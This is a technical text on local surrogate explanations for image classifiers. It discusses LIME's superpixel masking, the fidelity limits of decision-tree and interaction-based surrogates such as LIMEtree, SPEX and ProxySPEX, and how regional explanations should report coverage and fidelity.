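To explain a single photograph, LIME hides parts of it and measures how f's output changes. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, describe the procedure, which has five main steps:

1. Divide the photograph into m superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels.
2. Draw random masks. A mask is a list of m ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 hides it.
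3. For each mask, paint every hidden superpixel in its own average colour and submit the resulting image to f.
4. Give each masked image a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula, with one coefficient per superpixel, to f's probability for the chosen class.

With 20 superpixels, about 1,000 masks are enough to reduce the expected extra error to 0.01, if a linear surrogate can explain half the variance.

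Each superpixel is either visible or hidden, so there are 2^m possible masks.

| Superpixels (m) | Possible masks (2^m) | Masks that hide at most a tenth of the superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 93 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 1 in 475 million |

The last column shows that random masks rarely produce an image close to the original photograph. Most hide about half of the superpixels, and LIME's weighting does little to correct for this. With the cosine distance and default settings that Sokol and Flach use, an image with half its superpixels hidden still gets about half the weight of the original. The explanation therefore depends heavily on how f responds to photographs with large parts missing.

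A linear formula also leaves out interactions between superpixels. In one of Sokol and Flach's examples, a network gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. LIME assigned coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3 to the two most important of its 11 superpixels. With only the first visible, the probability was already 77%. Uncovering the second raised it by four percentage points, not the 30 expected from its coefficient.

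### Perfect fidelity over a finite set

Sokol and Flach replace the linear formula with a decision tree that branches on whether individual superpixels are visible. They offer two guarantees of perfect fidelity, one of which applies to small trees. In that case, each leaf stores f's output for the least-masked image that reaches it, so the tree matches f exactly on one image per leaf. In an example with a dog, a tennis ball and eight superpixels, a tree with four leaves has this guarantee for only four of the 256 masked images.

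The stronger guarantee requires a leaf for every mask. The tree becomes a lookup table of f's outputs, so it matches f on all 256 images. A program can search the table for answers to particular questions, so people don't have to read all of it. For example, Sokol and Flach asked what would make the network predict "golden retriever" while the ball stayed visible. Hiding two other superpixels gave that class a probability of 91%. But a complete table for 20 superpixels needs more than a million queries, and one for 50 is infeasible.

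Neither guarantee covers fidelity on natural images. Only one of the 256 images in this example is an ordinary photograph, and the rest contain solid black patches. The table has no entry for the same dog from another angle, or for any other photograph. Some of its entries also describe behaviour that hardly matters in practice. For example, when black patches covered the ball and most of the dog, the network's top prediction was "volcano", at 17%.

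The choice of fill colour can change the explanation too. When all but one superpixel of the Eskimo dog photograph were painted in their average colours, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" a 77% probability. When they were painted black instead, that probability fell to 9% and "Siberian husky" became the top prediction at 59%. Two surrogates fitted with different fills could therefore each match f perfectly on their own masked images and still explain the same photograph differently.

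### More realistic alterations

Blurring superpixels, adding noise to them or changing their contrast makes masked images look more like photographs than painting over them does. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) tested these alterations on 25 pictures and distorted copies of them, using a Vision Transformer as the image classifier. They also replaced LIME's cosine distance between masks with MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look to people.

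With MS-SSIM, the explanations for a picture and its distorted copy were always closer on average than with the cosine distance. This closeness measures robustness rather than fidelity, since an explanation that never changed would score perfectly. Their experiment with two inputs, where they could sample from the true distribution, gives more direct support. The closer the artificial samples were to that distribution, the closer the surrogate was to one fitted to real samples. For images, a stronger alteration hides more of a superpixel but makes the result less realistic, so whoever builds the surrogate still has to compromise between the two.

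Fidelity can be modest even with very few regions. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) divided each of 40 retinal photographs into about seven superpixels and queried 50 masked versions. Their surrogates predict how strongly a model detects lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, rather than which class it assigns. These detection scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, or from a vision-language model that answered questions about the photograph. The next table gives the average R² for a linear surrogate and for XGBoost, which sums the predictions of many small trees, under two ways of measuring how far a masked version is from the original.

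| Source of scores | Distance | Linear surrogate | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | Cosine | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| MedSAM | Wasserstein | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Vision-language model | Cosine | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Vision-language model | Wasserstein | 0.36 | 0.51 |

XGBoost's advantage suggests that interactions between superpixels matter. But the paper's fidelity formula averages over all 50 masks, so some of XGBoost's lead may come from memorising them. A sum of many trees is also harder to interpret than seven coefficients. Seven superpixels allow only 128 masks, so testing all of them would have taken about 2.5 times as many queries and left nothing to estimate.

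Mollapour and colleagues also tried to include Gemini, a commercial model, but had to leave it out of the full evaluation. They believe the provider's safeguards wrongly flagged the many altered retinal images as an automated attack. The number of queries can therefore be a practical limit even when each query is cheap.

### Needing fewer masks when few interactions matter

A surrogate can include interactions without querying every mask if only a few of them matter. Let zᵢ be +1 if superpixel i is visible and −1 if it is hidden. Any function of the masks can then be written as

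f(z) = Σ_T c_T · Πᵢ∈T zᵢ,

where T runs over all 2^m sets of superpixels. A linear surrogate keeps only the constant and the terms with one superpixel. If, say, 200 of the other coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero, the task is to find those 200 without checking all 2^m.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) does this by choosing masks that sort the coefficients into groups, most of which contain no more than one large coefficient. Further masks, based on an error-correcting code, change the signs of the coefficients in a pattern that identifies which set of superpixels each large coefficient belongs to. With 100 features and interactions of up to five features, the method needs about 20,000 queries.

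Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Boosted trees are good at finding interactions with this structure, so the method fits them to f's outputs on random masks and then extracts the largest coefficients. The tested budgets were 2 to 8 times m·log₂(m) masks, or about 560 to 2,300 queries for 50 superpixels, compared with 10^15 possible masks.

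Neither paper benchmarks the method on an ordinary image classifier. Kang and colleagues' three benchmarks use text, and their only image example is a photograph of a dog with a basketball, where the dog and the ball together contributed more to the model's description than the sum of their separate effects. Butler and colleagues tested a model that scores how well photographs match their captions, using 60 to 85 image patches and words as features. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks after a linear surrogate had levelled off. Butler and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, but the features were training images, not parts of a photograph.

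Both methods depend on assumptions about f. SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and boosted trees do worse if a large interaction has no smaller ones within it, as in the earlier example of two matching pixels. Even an accurate list of 200 interactions would be hard to read.

### Nearby samples that are not near

Some local surrogates use the original inputs instead of superpixels and sample points around the example they explain. With many inputs, few random points are close to any given point. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Of a million random points, about 393,000 are within a distance of 1 from the mean with two inputs, and about 170 with ten. With 20 inputs, it would take roughly 6 billion points to expect a single one that close.

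LIME's version for tabular data draws points from the whole input space and gives nearby ones more weight, so with many inputs the fit may depend on a few points. LEMON, a variant of LIME, samples the neighbourhood directly by choosing a random direction and then a distance. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) found that LEMON's root mean squared error was on average 47% lower than LIME's across five tabular datasets. Replacing LEMON's linear formula with a set of joined line segments lowered the error by another 32%.

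For example, for a random forest trained on breast cancer data with 32 inputs, the error at one neighbourhood size was 0.103 with LIME, 0.038 with LEMON and 0.015 with line segments. The first improvement came from better samples and the second from a better format, much as in the error budget for global surrogates. However, Shrestha and colleagues drew their test points the same way as LEMON's training points, which may have favoured LEMON, and none of the datasets contained images.

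When an image has many dimensions, few points sampled evenly from a ball around it fall close to it. A ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power d, the number of dimensions, so the share of points within 99% of the radius is 0.99^d, or 0.04% for d = 784. The rest lie in the outer 1% of the radius, and each is the original image with random noise added. Averaging over these samples gives almost no information about fidelity closer to the image, where Burger's surrogates were least accurate even with two inputs.

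### From many local models to a few

Local surrogates could in principle cover all the images, but the number needed may be enormous. Suppose f(x) = x₁² + … + x_d², where the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Splitting the ranges of s inputs in half creates 2^s regions, and fitting the best linear formula in each gives a combined R² of (15/16)·(s/d). With 784 inputs, 1,024 regions explain only 1.2% of the variance, and explaining 90% takes about 10^227 regions. An additive surrogate, though, can reproduce this function exactly.

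Low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of regions, but there may still be too many to manage. Covering an m-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^m of them, the same factor that applied earlier to labelled images. If f behaves similarly in many places, one formula can serve several regions, so the surrogate can need far fewer formulas than regions.

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, rely on such similarities. They start with several hundred local models and apply each one to every item in the dataset, not just to the item it was built for. A greedy algorithm then selects a few models, adding whichever helps most at each step. One version maximises coverage, which they define as the share of items on which at least one selected model g comes within a tolerance ε of f:

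coverage = (1/n) · (number of items x for which min_g loss(g(x), f(x)) ≤ ε).

Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the same number of models. Other versions minimise average error or balance average error and coverage.

The tests covered 12 tabular datasets with at most 57 columns, and no image datasets. Five local models often matched f about as well as the full set of 500. Fidelity also levelled off quickly as the initial set grew, so the builder doesn't need a local model for every item. In one example, four models chosen from 500 summarised a classifier of particle collisions, and their coefficients agreed with physical theory.

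High coverage doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because coverage is calculated by choosing the best model for each item after seeing f's output. Five constant models that output 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover every probability to within 0.1 without using the input. A usable explanation also needs a rule for choosing the model. Seppäläinen and colleagues give each new item the model assigned to the most similar training item. On a dataset of personal incomes, a single global linear model covered only about 60% of the items but did better on new items than even the full set of local models.

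This choice would be harder for photographs, because two pictures of the same object can differ in almost every pixel. LIME's superpixel models also can't serve as the starting set, because each photograph has its own superpixels. The local models would need inputs that are defined the same way for every photograph, such as concept scores.

### What a regional explanation should report

A reader needs to know which region a regional explanation covers, how many images that region contains, how well the explanation matches f there, and what it leaves out. The next table gives two invented examples.

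| | One photograph | One kind of photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The 1,024 images made by blacking out any of ten superpixels | Daytime photographs from one camera |
| Coverage | One photograph | 18% of the evaluation photographs |
| Fidelity inside the region | R² of 0.81 on 200 masks not used for fitting | 91% agreement on 400 new photographs, with a margin of 6.8 points; always giving the most common class scores 74% |
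| Left unexplained | All other photographs, and other changes to this one, such as moving the dog | The other 82%, including all night-time photographs |

Readers must be able to tell whether a new image belongs to the region without comparing g with f. Otherwise, a builder could define the region as all images on which the two agree, and fidelity would always be 100%. Any claim about the whole model must also count the images that no surrogate covers. If a set of regional surrogates covers 60% of the photographs and agrees with f on 90% of those, it reproduces f's answer on 54% of all photographs.
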